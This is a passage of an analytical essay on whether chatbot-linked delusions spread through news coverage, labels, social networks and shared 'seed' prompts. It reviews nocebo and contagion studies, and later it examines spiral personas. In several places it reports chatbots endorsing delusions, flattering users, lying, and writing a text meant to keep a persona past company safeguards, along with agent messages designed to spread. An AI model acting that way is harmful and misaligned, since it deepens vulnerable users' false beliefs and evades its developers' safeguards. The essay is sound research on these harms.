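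A study of Australian wind farms found 129 people who had ever complained about noise or health, about one in 254 of those living within five kilometres. Of these, 94 lived near six wind farms that opposition groups had targeted, and 116 first complained after 2009, when those groups began raising health concerns alongside their other objections. Thirty-three wind farms had never received a complaint, and nobody had complained in two of the states. At Crookwell in New South Wales, turbines had been running for thirteen and a half years before anyone complained. At Macarthur in Victoria, complaints began two days after the first two of 140 turbines started turning.

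Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The 33 complaint-free wind farms had an estimated 21,633 people living nearby, but 12,500 of them lived near just two sites with a single small turbine each. A fairer comparison includes only the 34 large wind farms, 18 of which had no complaints. One of those 18, Wattle Point, had 55 turbines and 560 neighbours and had run for seven years.

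More seriously, Chapman and colleagues counted complaints rather than symptoms. A campaign may persuade people who already slept badly to blame the turbines and write to the company, which would increase reporting without increasing illness. Campaigners may also have chosen places where residents were already unhappy. The history of complaints therefore shows that publicity shaped who complained and when, but not that it made anyone feel worse.

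*The Link between Health Complaints and Wind Turbines* (Crichton, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which volunteers first watched material from the internet suggesting that infrasound from wind farms causes symptoms. The researchers then exposed them to real infrasound and, at another time, to sham infrasound. Neither the volunteers nor the staff running the sessions knew which was which. In both conditions, the volunteers reported more symptoms, and stronger ones, than before exposure, with the increase concentrated in the symptoms the material had described as typical of infrasound. Crichton and colleagues attribute this to people anxiously checking themselves for the symptoms they had been warned about, a process that also feeds outbreaks of mass psychogenic illness. Other experiments found that favourable information could reduce symptoms and improve mood.

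Similar results exist for other technologies. People who had watched a television report on the dangers of Wi-Fi were more likely to develop symptoms after exposure to a fake signal. In two experiments reanalysed in *Symptom Presentation in Idiopathic Environmental Intolerance With Attribution to Electromagnetic Fields*, people who considered themselves sensitive to phone masts felt worse when they thought a mast was on, whether or not it was. *Should Limit Values Be Set for Infrasound Caused by Wind Turbines?* reports that people who blamed wind-farm infrasound for their symptoms were no more sensitive to it than others.

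The comparison with chatbots is limited because infrasound from wind turbines seems to do nothing to the body, whereas chat logs show chatbots endorsing delusions and occasionally encouraging self-harm. A nocebo effect could add to this harm, but the rest of it would still be real.

News coverage could plausibly add only complaints that anxiety can produce. A man who uses a chatbot every evening might read that heavy users lose touch with reality. He starts checking whether the world feels strange, which tends to make it feel strange, and then lies awake worrying about it. He may also start to see ordinary lapses of concentration as damage, or conclude from a normal habit that he is dependent. If he hadn't read the coverage, he might have had no symptoms.

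It is much harder to see how expectation could produce a delusion. The man fears that his beliefs may be false, while someone with a delusion is convinced that theirs are true. A warning about AI-associated delusions therefore makes an ordinary reader more likely to doubt their beliefs. It could still contribute indirectly to delusions in people prone to psychosis, because worry can keep them awake, and Ms. A lost sleep before both of her episodes. Nothing in the wind-farm research suggests that expecting a suicidal crisis brings one on.

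### Names that change the people they describe

Crichton and colleagues also blame the name "Wind Turbine Syndrome", which made a list of common complaints sound like a recognised disease. People who use such a name for their symptoms tend to worry more about the supposed cause and are less likely to be reassured by scientific findings that it isn't responsible. Google searches combining turbines with "syndrome" and "health" began to rise in 2008, as publicity for Pierpont's book grew. "AI psychosis" is also a medical-sounding name that spread through the media before doctors had agreed on what it covered.

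The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the best-known account of how a name can change the people it describes. People who learn that they belong to a category may start to act and see themselves differently. Experts then adjust the category to fit the changed people, and the cycle starts again. Hacking called this a looping effect, and his main example was multiple personality. Doctors had recorded only a handful of cases in the decades before 1970, but clinicians diagnosed thousands after popular books and films covered the condition and a network of American therapists began to look for it. The number of personalities per patient also rose from two or three to a dozen or more.

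The historian Edward Shorter argued similarly that each period has a pool of bodily symptoms that doctors accept as signs of real disease, and that people in distress unknowingly draw on it. In the nineteenth century, many developed paralysed limbs. As neurologists learned to show that such limbs were physically sound, patients increasingly had fatigue and pain, which are harder to disprove. The children who lost the use of their arms at a London school in 1907 fit this account well. But both Hacking and Shorter relied on historical records, which make it hard to separate changes in patients from changes in doctors.

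In 2023 the psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed a testable version of a similar idea, which they called the prevalence inflation hypothesis. Reported mental health problems have risen alongside campaigns to raise awareness of them. They suggest that part of the rise is better recognition of problems people already had, but that some people also come to interpret mild distress as a disorder, which can change how they see themselves and what they do. For example, a teenager who decides that her nerves are an anxiety disorder may start to avoid parties. Avoidance makes anxiety worse, and her additional symptoms then seem to confirm the label.

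The evidence is mixed. In an Australian trial, teenagers who took lessons in managing emotions reported somewhat more depression and anxiety afterwards than those who had ordinary classes. A large British trial of mindfulness lessons found no overall benefit and some signs of harm among pupils who already had symptoms. But both programmes mainly taught skills, so they are at best indirect tests of how a label affects people. In a more direct trial, healthy young adults who attended a workshop on attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder became more likely to think that they had it, although their symptoms had not increased. This supports the claim that awareness can lead people to misread themselves, but not that it then worsens their symptoms.

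Crichton and colleagues cite a Canadian analysis in which the symptoms of people near wind turbines were about as common in the general population. Many of these people had probably begun to blame the turbines for complaints they already had. Awareness may also lead people with a serious illness to seek treatment sooner, which would raise the number of recorded cases while reducing the harm.

### Calling it "AI psychosis"

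Suppose a woman going through a divorce talks to a chatbot until three every morning and feels foggy and detached the next day. She reads about "AI psychosis" and decides that she has it. If she was becoming psychotic, the article helped her notice. If she was only exhausted and lonely, one more person now says she has "AI psychosis" without any increase in the number of people with delusions. The article has harmed her only if the label makes things worse, for instance because she becomes afraid of her own mind and stops seeing friends.

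Relatives can apply the label too. A man might spend his weekends developing a theory of physics with a chatbot and talk about little else. His wife reads an article, recognises him in it and tells him that he is psychotic. She may be right, and may get him help in time. But if she is wrong, he could stop telling her about the theory and discuss it only with the chatbot, which never calls him ill. She may then see his secrecy as a further symptom, which would reinforce her belief that he is psychotic.

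Such judgements affect the data, because relatives, partners and friends supplied 90 of the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed. Raters found descriptions consistent with delusional beliefs in 102 of the 185. The other 83 may well describe serious harm, but calling all 185 "AI psychosis" would overstate the number of people with apparent delusions by about 80 per cent.

People most easily overextend the label "AI psychosis" to beliefs about AI itself. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) cites polling in which around 10 per cent of adults thought that AI was already conscious. People who say so in public risk being accused of "AI psychosis". Yet the World Health Organization's definition of a delusion excludes beliefs that other people share or that a culture ordinarily accepts, so it is doubtful that a belief held by one adult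 in ten qualifies. Pollak and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists may have to rely less on what a person believes and more on how the belief affects their life. By that standard, a woman who thinks her chatbot has feelings and goes to work as usual is not a case.

The label can therefore lead to more self-diagnoses, worry and family conflict, and possibly to more people describing themselves as dependent. There is little reason to think it can cause a psychotic illness in someone who is only enthusiastic or exhausted.

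### AI as a theme for delusions

People with psychosis have built the technology of their day into their delusions for more than a century (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026, *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*). After the internet spread, patients reported that websites and satellites were manipulating them. News coverage of AI gives someone who is already falling ill another explanation for the feeling that something is controlling or watching them, even if they have never used a chatbot. Some patients with AI-themed delusions have no chatbot use in their records.

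Coverage could therefore raise the number of delusions about AI without raising the number of people with delusions. Imagine a hospital that admits 100 people with psychosis every year. One year, 20 of them believe that satellites or websites control them. Three years later, 5 believe this and 15 believe that an AI controls them. A doctor who counted only the AI-themed cases would mistake this change for an epidemic.

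A patient like this may have a psychotic illness that would have developed anyway, with AI supplying only its content. Tong and colleagues distinguish such cases from psychosis brought on by AI-related stress, from mania or depression with AI-themed delusions, and from strongly held ideas that a flattering chatbot has reinforced but that fall short of psychosis. They conclude that existing reports cannot reliably tell these apart. This makes it hard to know whether news coverage causes new illness or only gives an AI theme to illness that would have occurred anyway, which requires only that the patient has heard of AI.

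Pollak and colleagues suggest that years of headlines about thinking machines could loosen people's sense of what counts as a mind, including among people who don't use chatbots. Someone who later has a startling conversation with a chatbot may then find it easier to believe that it is conscious, since serious people seem to treat this as possible. If so, public discussion could make some readers more receptive to chatbots' encouragement, and so add to the number of AI-associated delusions as well as supplying a theme for them. Pollak and colleagues have not tested this possibility. Coverage of the harms may even have the opposite effect, because a reader who has heard of people becoming deluded in this way has a reason to doubt a chatbot that claims to be conscious.

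## What network studies show about emotional and psychiatric contagion

People pick up beliefs and symptoms from friends, classmates and online acquaintances, as well as from news stories. How far a harm spreads from person to person depends on its reproduction number, the average number of further cases each case causes. Suppose chatbots directly cause 100 cases of AI-associated delusions, and each case leads on average to 0.3 more. The first 100 cases lead to 30, those 30 lead to 9, and those 9 lead to about 3. The chain eventually dies out, and the total approaches 100 / (1 − 0.3), or about 143 cases.

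In this example, contagion adds 43 cases without causing an epidemic. The total rises steeply as the reproduction number approaches one. With 100 initial cases, it reaches 200 at a reproduction number of 0.5 and 1,000 at 0.9. Above one, each round of cases is larger than the last until few susceptible people are left. Below one, the monthly count can keep growing only if something else, such as more people starting to use chatbots, keeps producing more initial cases. A long rise in cases can therefore happen with weak contagion or none.

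People can also differ widely from the average in how many cases they set off. Jan Zimmermann, whose videos the German tic patients seem to have copied, may have set off dozens of cases, while most of those patients probably set off none. Nobody appears to have estimated a reproduction number for AI-associated delusions.

### One contact or several

One contact is usually enough to spread a simple contagion, such as measles or gossip. In a complex contagion, people usually need contact with several sources before they adopt a behaviour. Simple contagions spread fastest through ties between otherwise unconnected groups, because each tie carries them to new people. Complex contagions tend to stall at these ties, because one person rarely persuades anyone alone. They spread better in clusters, where people's contacts also know one another and several of them can recommend the same behaviour.

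Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested how network structure affects the spread of behavior among 1,528 people recruited from health websites. Each had six or eight anonymous "health buddies" whom they could not contact directly. Centola randomly assigned people to clustered networks, where buddies shared buddies, or random networks, where they mostly did not. Whenever someone registered for a new health forum, their buddies received an email inviting them to join.

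Across six pairs of networks, an average of 54 per cent of people joined in the clustered networks and 38 per cent in the random ones. Joining also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were more likely to join after a second email than after one, and slightly more likely again after a third. Centola assigned everyone's buddies at random, so similarity between buddies cannot explain the result.

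Deciding that a chatbot is conscious is a much bigger step than registering for a free forum, and probably takes at least as much reinforcement. If so, one strange post would convince few readers, while a small group whose members all described the same experience might convince many more. But a reader who tries out an idea from a post may find that their own chatbot agrees, and could treat that as a second, independent source. Nobody seems to have tested whether people do this.

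### Small changes in what Facebook users wrote

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the largest experiment on emotional contagion, which ran on Facebook for one week in January 2012. Facebook hid some posts from the News Feeds of 689,003 users. One group saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each of these posts had between a 10 and a 90 per cent chance of being hidden at any viewing. Two control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Software counted the positive and negative words in the users' own posts.

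People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word and 0.4 more negative words per 1,000 words. People who saw fewer negative posts used 0.7 fewer negative words and 0.6 more positive ones. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, which researchers could detect only because the sample was so large.

Random assignment makes it likely that the posts caused these changes, but the researchers measured users' words, not their moods. Users may simply have matched the tone of their feeds. Kramer and colleagues reasonably reply that mimicry alone cannot explain why people who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive words. Still, someone might write more cheerfully for a cheerful audience without feeling happier. Even if moods did change, such a small shift over one week is very weak evidence about depression, let alone delusions.

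The journal's editor-in-chief later wrote, in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014), that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and of letting people opt out. The researchers had relied on users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, cited such ethical concerns as a reason to observe Twitter users for a week without altering what they saw. This avoided manipulating anyone but gave up the random assignment that made the Facebook result convincing. No one appears to have repeated the Facebook experiment directly in 2025 or 2026.

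Researchers can keep some of that advantage by using the weather. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) found that rain changed the emotional content of Facebook users' posts and of posts by their friends in cities where it was not raining. For each person the rain affected directly, about one or two others changed how they wrote. The study counted changes in wording, not new cases of an illness, so this does not amount to a reproduction number above one. But it does support the view that emotional expression can spread through text alone.

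### Why friends can resemble each other without any influence

Researchers cannot ethically assign people at random to have a psychotic friend, so they mostly study illness by observing who is affected and who knows whom. Affected people often know one another. This clustering can result from contagion or from homophily, the tendency of similar people to be connected.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, explain the problem with two friends, Ian and Joey. Joey jumps off a bridge, and later Ian does too. Joey may have inspired him. But perhaps they became friends through a love of roller coasters, which came from a taste for thrills that also led each of them to jump. The causes then run like this:

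Joey jumps ← Joey's taste for thrills → friendship ← Ian's taste for thrills → Ian jumps later

Joey's jump does not cause Ian's in this example, but it still helps to predict it, because it suggests that Joey likes thrills, and people who like thrills tend to have friends who do too. The order of events does not show whether Joey influenced Ian, since Joey jumps first in either case. Shalizi and Thomas proved that if nobody has measured the taste for thrills, observations alone cannot separate its effect from Joey's influence without strong extra assumptions.

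The same thing could happen among chatbot users. Suppose one user in ten has a strong but unrecorded interest in mysticism. Of these, 20 per cent come to believe that their chatbot is awake, compared with 1 per cent of everyone else. Overall, 2.9 per cent of users hold the belief. Suppose also that people with this interest are friends only with each other. A believer's friend would have a 14 per cent chance of believing it too, almost five times the average, even though nobody had influenced anybody.

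Shared exposure can also make friends alike. Two friends, Ian and Joey, might both jump off a bridge because it is collapsing. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats shared exposure, along with homophily, as a nearly universal problem in network research. In one of its examples, two students become friends because both have recently been injured, and the injuries also change their weight. Someone unaware of the injuries might conclude that one friend's weight gain had caused the other's.

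One-sided friendships do not reliably distinguish influence from a shared cause. Some researchers reasoned that if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared cause should affect both alike. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler used this argument in a well-known study of obesity. But Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and still found the lopsided pattern, which can arise when people named as friends differ systematically from those who name them.

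How much homophily matters depends on the behaviour. *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) studied 27.4 million users of Yahoo's messaging service after Yahoo launched a mobile application in July 2007. People with at least one friend who had adopted the application were nine times as likely to adopt it as randomly chosen people with no such friend. The researchers then compared them with people who had no such friend but were equally likely to have one, judging by 46 characteristics such as location, phone use and reading habits, and the ratio fell to about three.

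Aral and colleagues concluded that the usual methods overstated influence by 300 to 700 per cent, apparently meaning that those methods gave estimates three to seven times too large. Homophily explained just over half of the adoption among people with adopter friends. The remainder is an upper limit on influence because, as Shalizi and Thomas point out, matching cannot remove the effect of unrecorded traits. Similarity also explained much of the tendency of friends to adopt within two days of each other, which other researchers had taken as a sign of influence. The overestimate was largest soon after the launch, when adopters most resembled their adopter friends. If chatbot users follow the same pattern, the usual methods would overstate contagion most in the earliest cases of a new delusion.

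In *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, Eckles and Bakshy (2017) checked observational estimates against an experiment. Facebook had randomly hidden some links that users' friends had shared, so the researchers could measure how much seeing a link increased the chance of sharing it. A simple comparison without random assignment overstated this effect by 320 per cent. Adjusting for common variables such as demographics barely helped. Adjusting for closely related past behaviour removed 91 per cent of the error, and a model with more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97 per cent.

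Good records can therefore nearly solve the problem for behaviours as frequent as sharing links. But Eckles and Bakshy warn against expecting the same for rare or new behaviours, and delusions about chatbots are both rare and new.

Another check is to apply the same methods to outcomes that cannot be contagious. Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, did this with surveys of 4,300 to 5,400 American adolescents who had each named a friend. Having a friend with acne appeared to raise the odds of acne by 62 per cent, and having a friend with headaches appeared to raise the odds of headaches by 47 per cent. A teenager's height also appeared to rise by about a fifth of their friend's height. After the researchers adjusted for the teenagers' surroundings, all three effects shrank and none remained significant.

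Height is the only convincing example among Cohen-Cole and Fletcher's three outcomes. They call all three initial effects significant, but the 95 per cent intervals for acne (0.91 to 2.89) and headaches (0.93 to 2.33) include an odds ratio of 1, which means no effect. Headaches are also a poor placebo outcome because they spread among students in outbreaks such as the one in McMinnville. The interval for height is narrow, and having a tall friend does not make anyone taller, so a method that finds such an effect must be picking up something other than a friend's influence.

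### Mental disorders in Finnish school classes

Finnish pupils mostly do not choose their classmates, so studying school classes partly avoids the problem of homophily. In *Transmission of Mental Disorders in Adolescent Peer Networks*, Alho, Gutvilig and colleagues (2024) linked national school and health records for 713,809 people born between 1985 and 1997. Of these, 47,433 had been diagnosed with a mental disorder by the end of ninth grade, at about age 16. The researchers followed the rest for a median of 11 years, during which a quarter were diagnosed.

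The table gives hazard ratios, which compare the rate of new diagnoses among pupils who had diagnosed classmates with the rate among pupils who had none. For each specific disorder, the diagnosed classmates had the same type of disorder.

| Later diagnosis | One diagnosed classmate (95% interval) | More than one (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Any disorder, whole follow-up | 1.01 (1.00–1.02) | 1.05 (1.04–1.06) |
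| Any disorder, first year only | 1.09 (1.04–1.14) | 1.18 (1.13–1.24) |
| Mood disorder | 1.04 (1.02–1.06) | 1.10 (1.07–1.14) |
| Eating disorder | 1.10 (1.02–1.19) | 1.29 (1.03–1.63) |
| Schizophrenia spectrum | 1.11 (0.99–1.26) | 1.02 (0.42–2.45) |

Even if contagion explained the whole association, these figures would imply a very small reproduction number among classmates. An average class has about 18 pupils. If two of them have a diagnosis, a 5 per cent higher rate raises each of the other 16 pupils' chance of a later diagnosis by roughly one percentage point. That makes about 0.16 extra diagnoses in the class, or 0.08 for each diagnosed pupil. Friends outside the class could add to this, but 0.08 is far below one.

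Some of the association may also come from ascertainment, because the ratios were high in the first year, while disorders usually take time to develop and doctors take longer still to diagnose them. Alho and colleagues suggest that a classmate's diagnosis may make pupils who are already ill more willing to seek help. They also think that some disorders could spread through peer influence or long exposure to a depressed classmate's mood, but the records cannot show how much each of these contributes.

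Shared surroundings may explain part of the rest. Adjusting for differences between schools, areas and families reduced the first-year increase in mood disorders from 32 to 21 per cent, and better measurements might reduce it further. Adjusting for the school would not remove the influence of a bully or harsh teacher who affects only one class. Some pupils also enter special music or language classes through aptitude tests, which brings back some homophily. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Is Depression Contagious*, Alho concedes that the team cannot fully rule out such unmeasured causes.

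Alho's team published a follow-up in July 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *School Peer Groups May Influence Teens' Risk for Psychiatric Disorders* (2026), the effects were again modest, and the researchers still could not rule out unmeasured causes. But the associations were consistently stronger among schoolmates than among peers who lived in the same area. This is evidence against neighbourhood conditions as the main explanation, but it doesn't rule out conditions inside the school.

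*Assessing Peer Exposure at a Group Level*, a 2025 study of 19,058 Chinese pupils, found that those with a higher share of affected classmates later had more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Because the study measured symptoms rather than diagnoses, a greater willingness to see a doctor could not have produced the result. Pupils who hear more about anxiety may still describe themselves differently in a questionnaire, as the prevalence inflation hypothesis predicts.

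In Finland, *Spillover effect of mental disorders in adolescent peer networks* found that pupils with diagnosed classmates were also more likely to drop out of secondary school, mostly for reasons unrelated to a diagnosis of their own. Diagnosed classmates may disrupt everyone's education, or the classes may have differed in some other way that raised both diagnoses and dropout. The second explanation would weaken the case for contagion in the original study.

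The schizophrenia spectrum, which includes delusional disorders, is the row in the table most relevant to AI-associated delusions. The estimate for pupils with more than one diagnosed classmate rests on only five cases and is compatible with anything from less than half the usual rate to more than double it. When the researchers counted only classmates diagnosed in the previous three years, having at least one was linked to a 17 per cent higher rate, with an interval from 2 to 34 per cent. This is some evidence that a classmate's psychosis may affect a pupil's own risk, but it is much weaker than the evidence for mood disorders.

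### What data on chatbot users would have to contain

As with the eight cases in the imagined town, testing whether AI-associated delusions spread through a network would require records of people's contacts, what they had seen and when their delusions began. *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (2026) is a useful model because its public data contain a pseudonymised network of Twitter users' interactions and the time at which each user shared each conspiracy theory. Delusions are harder to date because, unlike posts, they have no timestamp. Researchers would have to look in chat logs for the first time a user voiced the belief, or ask the user and their relatives. The date on which someone contacted a clinic or support group would not be accurate enough, since it could be months after the delusion began.

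The data would also need to include a comparison group of people who had similar contacts and stayed well. For both groups, researchers would need to know about any psychosis, mania, lost sleep, drug use, and beliefs about consciousness or the supernatural before the contact. They would also need to know how heavily each person used chatbots and which model they used on which dates, to separate contagion from a model update that reached friends at the same time. Eckles and Bakshy's results suggest that past conversations on closely related subjects would be more useful than age and sex, but someone whose interest in AI began a week before the delusion may have no such conversations.

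Researchers would need to assess everyone for symptoms in the same way, whether or not a relative or doctor had noticed anything. Otherwise a person might seem to have caught an illness from a friend who went to hospital first, when the friend's family had only recognised the friend's symptoms sooner. Repeating the analysis with a trait that friends could not plausibly pass on, such as height, would help show whether similarity between friends was still being mistaken for influence.

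A study like this would have to be very large. Alho and colleagues had national records on more than 700,000 people, but only five schizophrenia-spectrum cases among pupils with more than one classmate diagnosed with such a disorder. An experiment would need fewer assumptions. With users' consent, a social media platform could randomly hide some posts about conscious chatbots and compare what people later believed. The experiment would probably detect changes in belief long before it had enough cases to detect a change in psychosis.

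## Prompts and chatbot characters that pass from user to user

A chatbot user can share a delusional belief online along with the prompts that drew strange replies from the chatbot. A reader who pastes those prompts into another chatbot may get similar replies, and if that reader posts the results, others can do the same. The chatbot produces most of what people pass on, whereas the German tic patients had to produce Jan Zimmermann's movements themselves.

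The best-documented example is the spiral persona, a mystical chatbot character that claimed to be awake and appeared in many users' conversations in 2025. It is named for its constant references to spirals. Some users have posted seed prompts, texts meant to bring out such a character in someone else's chatbot, so copying is clearly possible. It is much harder to tell how many of these characters were copied and how many arose because the users were all talking to the same model.

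### Lopez's search of Reddit

Most of the evidence comes from *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), by the software engineer Adele Lopez. Lopez went through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit. She set out to study psychosis linked to chatbots but concluded that it was uncommon among these users. Many cases looked benign to her, but in most she thought the character harmed its user, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs.

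These are Lopez's own judgements of public posts. She did not examine anyone, gave no rules for including an account and published no count. She named heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group of similar, unaffected users.

Lopez describes a typical sequence and gives a month in 2025 for each stage, but she warns that the timing varied a lot and that the stages did not always come in this order.

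- Awakening (April): a user, often with a long-dormant Reddit account, reports that ChatGPT has woken up.
- Dyad (May): the user and the character present themselves as a pair. The user posts long statements by the character about its own consciousness, and the account's earlier interests fade away.
- Project (June): the pair publish manifestos, campaign for AI rights, start online groups or share texts that bring out similar characters.
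- Spiral (July): the chatbot writes almost everything the account posts. Some users paste replies back and forth so that their chatbots can converse.
- Recovery (August): many users return to their old interests, some of them after catching the chatbot in an obvious lie.

Users share two kinds of text during the project stage. A seed prompt is usually short and describes or evokes the kind of character the user wants, sometimes in odd pseudocode. A "spore" is one or more saved files that define a particular character, so its user can bring it back in a new chat or move it to another company's model. Most spores are for private use, although some users publish theirs. Seed prompts matter more for contagion because they are meant to produce new characters for other people.

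Lopez found only a few transcripts of how these conversations began, but in those the user had often started with a seed found online. She tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half of them brought out a similar character. In this informal trial, she judged the results by their general feel and did not check how often an ordinary question about consciousness would have done the same. The result also may not have lasted. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* audited ChatGPT models using scripted opening messages, including one with spiral themes, and found that the behaviour of one version of GPT-5 reversed completely between August and October.

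Lopez's follow-up article, *Parasitic AI* (CivAI, 2026), gives seeds a smaller role, reporting that the characters usually appeared without one. It also reports that about 30 per cent of cases led to a project. The later account is probably more reliable about seeds, because the earlier remark rested on so few transcripts.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many readers would have to paste a seed for a chain to sustain itself. If half of the readers who paste a seed get the character, and 30 per cent of those readers post a seed of their own, about seven readers would have to paste each person's seed to produce one new poster (7 × 0.5 × 0.3 is roughly 1). The real number is probably higher, since many projects did not involve seeds and Lopez could only find users who had posted. A popular post might reach seven willing readers, but most posts probably would not.

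### A sudden start in spring 2025

Lopez found almost nothing resembling this pattern before January 2025, although OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024. A few cases followed, and the number rose sharply at the start of April. Lopez suspects that an update on 27 March caused the rise. Many people blamed the overly sycophantic update that OpenAI acknowledged in late April, but she points out that the rise had already begun. Users often attributed the rise to the memory feature released on 10 April, but that also seems slightly too late to have started it.

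A sudden start among users of one model fits a change in that model better than spread between people, which usually builds more gradually. But the trickle early in the year could have been that gradual phase. Lopez also dated the rise by reading posts rather than counting cases, and Pollak and colleagues noted in 2026 that nobody had yet quantified it.

### Characters that users carry between conversations

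Private chat logs support part of this account. Moore and colleagues analysed the logs of 19 people. One of them, who repeatedly engaged in sexual roleplay, asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its character despite the company's safeguards. The user pasted this text into several conversations and kept revising it, and the chatbot claimed that the text had caused "emergent behavior". Lopez would call such a text a spore. Other participants devised rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next, or to check that it was still the same one. Six of the 19 logs contained some kind of ritual.

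The logs therefore confirm that a user can carry a character from one conversation to another, and that people do this in private as well as for an audience, but they do not show one user passing a character to another. None of the 28 features that Moore and colleagues coded concerned where a user had found a prompt. Researchers could still look for evidence of this by searching the same logs for passages that match seeds already posted online.

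### The same themes without any copying

The main alternative explanation to contagion is that one model gives many users the same themes independently. Lopez reports in the CivAI article that GPT-4o would produce the spiral themes in consistent vocabulary without a seed and with very little encouragement. Similarly, Anthropic had found that two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 tended to drift into spiritual language when they talked to each other. One message Anthropic published was full of spiral emojis.

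Models from several other companies do this too. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers let models converse with themselves and had another model sort the conversations into phases. One model from each of the Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families reached the spiritual phases before the halfway point and stayed there. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) used a simpler method. GPT, Claude and Gemini models were prompted to keep attending to their own processing, and they produced reports of inner experience. These reports were more alike across companies than the same models' answers in the control conditions. A seed prompt may therefore need to contain very little information, because much of the character is already available in the model.

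In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) give another reason to discount shared imagery. They used a language model to write messages designed to spread an idea among AI agents, then repeatedly selected and revised the ones that spread best. Talk of resonance, echoes and mirrors appeared in 29 per cent of the model's initial messages and 22 per cent of the successful ones. When the researchers removed hints from the instructions, such as references to wiped memories, the figure was 23 per cent. These themes evidently came mostly from the model's own tendencies, not from selection for what spreads. Almost every other model the researchers tested had similar tendencies.

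Any model trained after spring 2025 may have learned the themes from users' posts. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a critique published on a personal website, argues that output from such models cannot count as independent evidence, and suggests asking neutral questions of models that predate the surge. This objection weakens the evidence from the newest models, but it can't explain how the surge began. If there was almost no spiral material online before 2025, GPT-4o can hardly have learned the character from it.

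### Observations that would favour copying

The two explanations agree about some observations and differ about others.

| Observation | Same model, no copying | Copying between users | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared imagery, such as spirals and mirrors | Expected | Expected | Common |
| Sudden start among users of one model | Expected | Possible, but less likely | Lopez dates it to early April 2025 |
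| Same long, odd string in two users' chats | Very unlikely | Expected | No published search |
| User had pasted another user's post before the character appeared | Not expected | Expected | A few transcripts |
| Character appears in a model that rarely produces it unprompted | Unlikely | Expected | Reported, usually after the same person had used ChatGPT |

An identical string would be the most convincing evidence that a seed had spread. If a seed contains a misspelled invented word and the same misspelling turns up in a stranger's chat a week later, the stranger almost certainly copied it, directly or through someone else. A single unusual name is much weaker evidence. Milička and Bednářová (2026) generated a collection of stories with 12 models for *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, and the older models tended to call every small animal "Pip". If two users' chatbots choose the same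 name, the model may simply favor that name. Researchers would need to run the model many times without the seed to see how often it produces the name anyway.

Experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest why exact strings are worth looking for. They passed messages along chains of AI agents that kept their files but not their conversations after each meeting. When the agents put a message into their own words, its content tended to change. After several steps, one message about the rights of AI systems no longer mentioned rights and kept only the idea of a "chain of minds". Messages with instructions to copy them exactly changed much less. A person who pastes a seed also copies it exactly, so a seed could pass through many people with its oddities intact.

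Posting order alone doesn't establish that a chatbot character passed from one user to another. Suppose a woman posts a seed prompt on Monday, and a man who commented on it announces on Friday that his chatbot has woken up. He may have pasted her seed into his chatbot, or his chatbot may have started talking about spirals two weeks earlier, which led him to her post. They may also have joined the same forum because they were already alike (homophily), without either influencing the other. A researcher would need the man's chat log to tell whether the character appeared before or after he used the seed.

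The appearance of spiral personas in chatbots other than ChatGPT is weaker evidence of spread between users than it once seemed. Lopez found hardly any users of other chatbots with spiral personas who had not used ChatGPT first, which suggests that people were carrying the character across. But someone who moves their own character from ChatGPT to Claude has not passed it to another person. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* reports that users of different companies' chatbots kept encountering similar themes, but this can happen without copying, since several models produce such themes when they talk to themselves.

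Some users were upset to find other people posting what they had thought were their own discoveries. Lopez counts this as evidence that the themes arose independently. Their reaction suggests that they had not knowingly copied anyone, but they may have forgotten reading the ideas elsewhere. Lopez also says it is unclear how much the users share an ideology and how much their chatbots have merely converged on similar themes.

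GPT-4o probably produced the character separately for many users, and copying then added some more cases. The online exchanges may have had a larger effect on what users did next. Using the same model can explain why two strangers both hear about spirals, but it doesn't explain as well why they join the same forum and start testing each other's prompts.

Copying may also work less well in a crowded feed than Lopez's trial suggests. When Papadopoulos and colleagues built a small imitation of a social network for AI agents, their usual method failed to produce a message that spread. The agents were more suspicious there, and unrelated posts diluted the message. They also examined Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such messages but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. However, a lonely user who hopes to meet a conscious machine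 may be much easier to persuade than an AI agent.

### Whether "parasite" is the right word

Lopez calls a spiral persona parasitic when it harms its user and promotes its own spread. She notes that parasites in nature need no intentions, but she also believes that the persona is the agent in these conversations and that the model is mostly the material it runs on.

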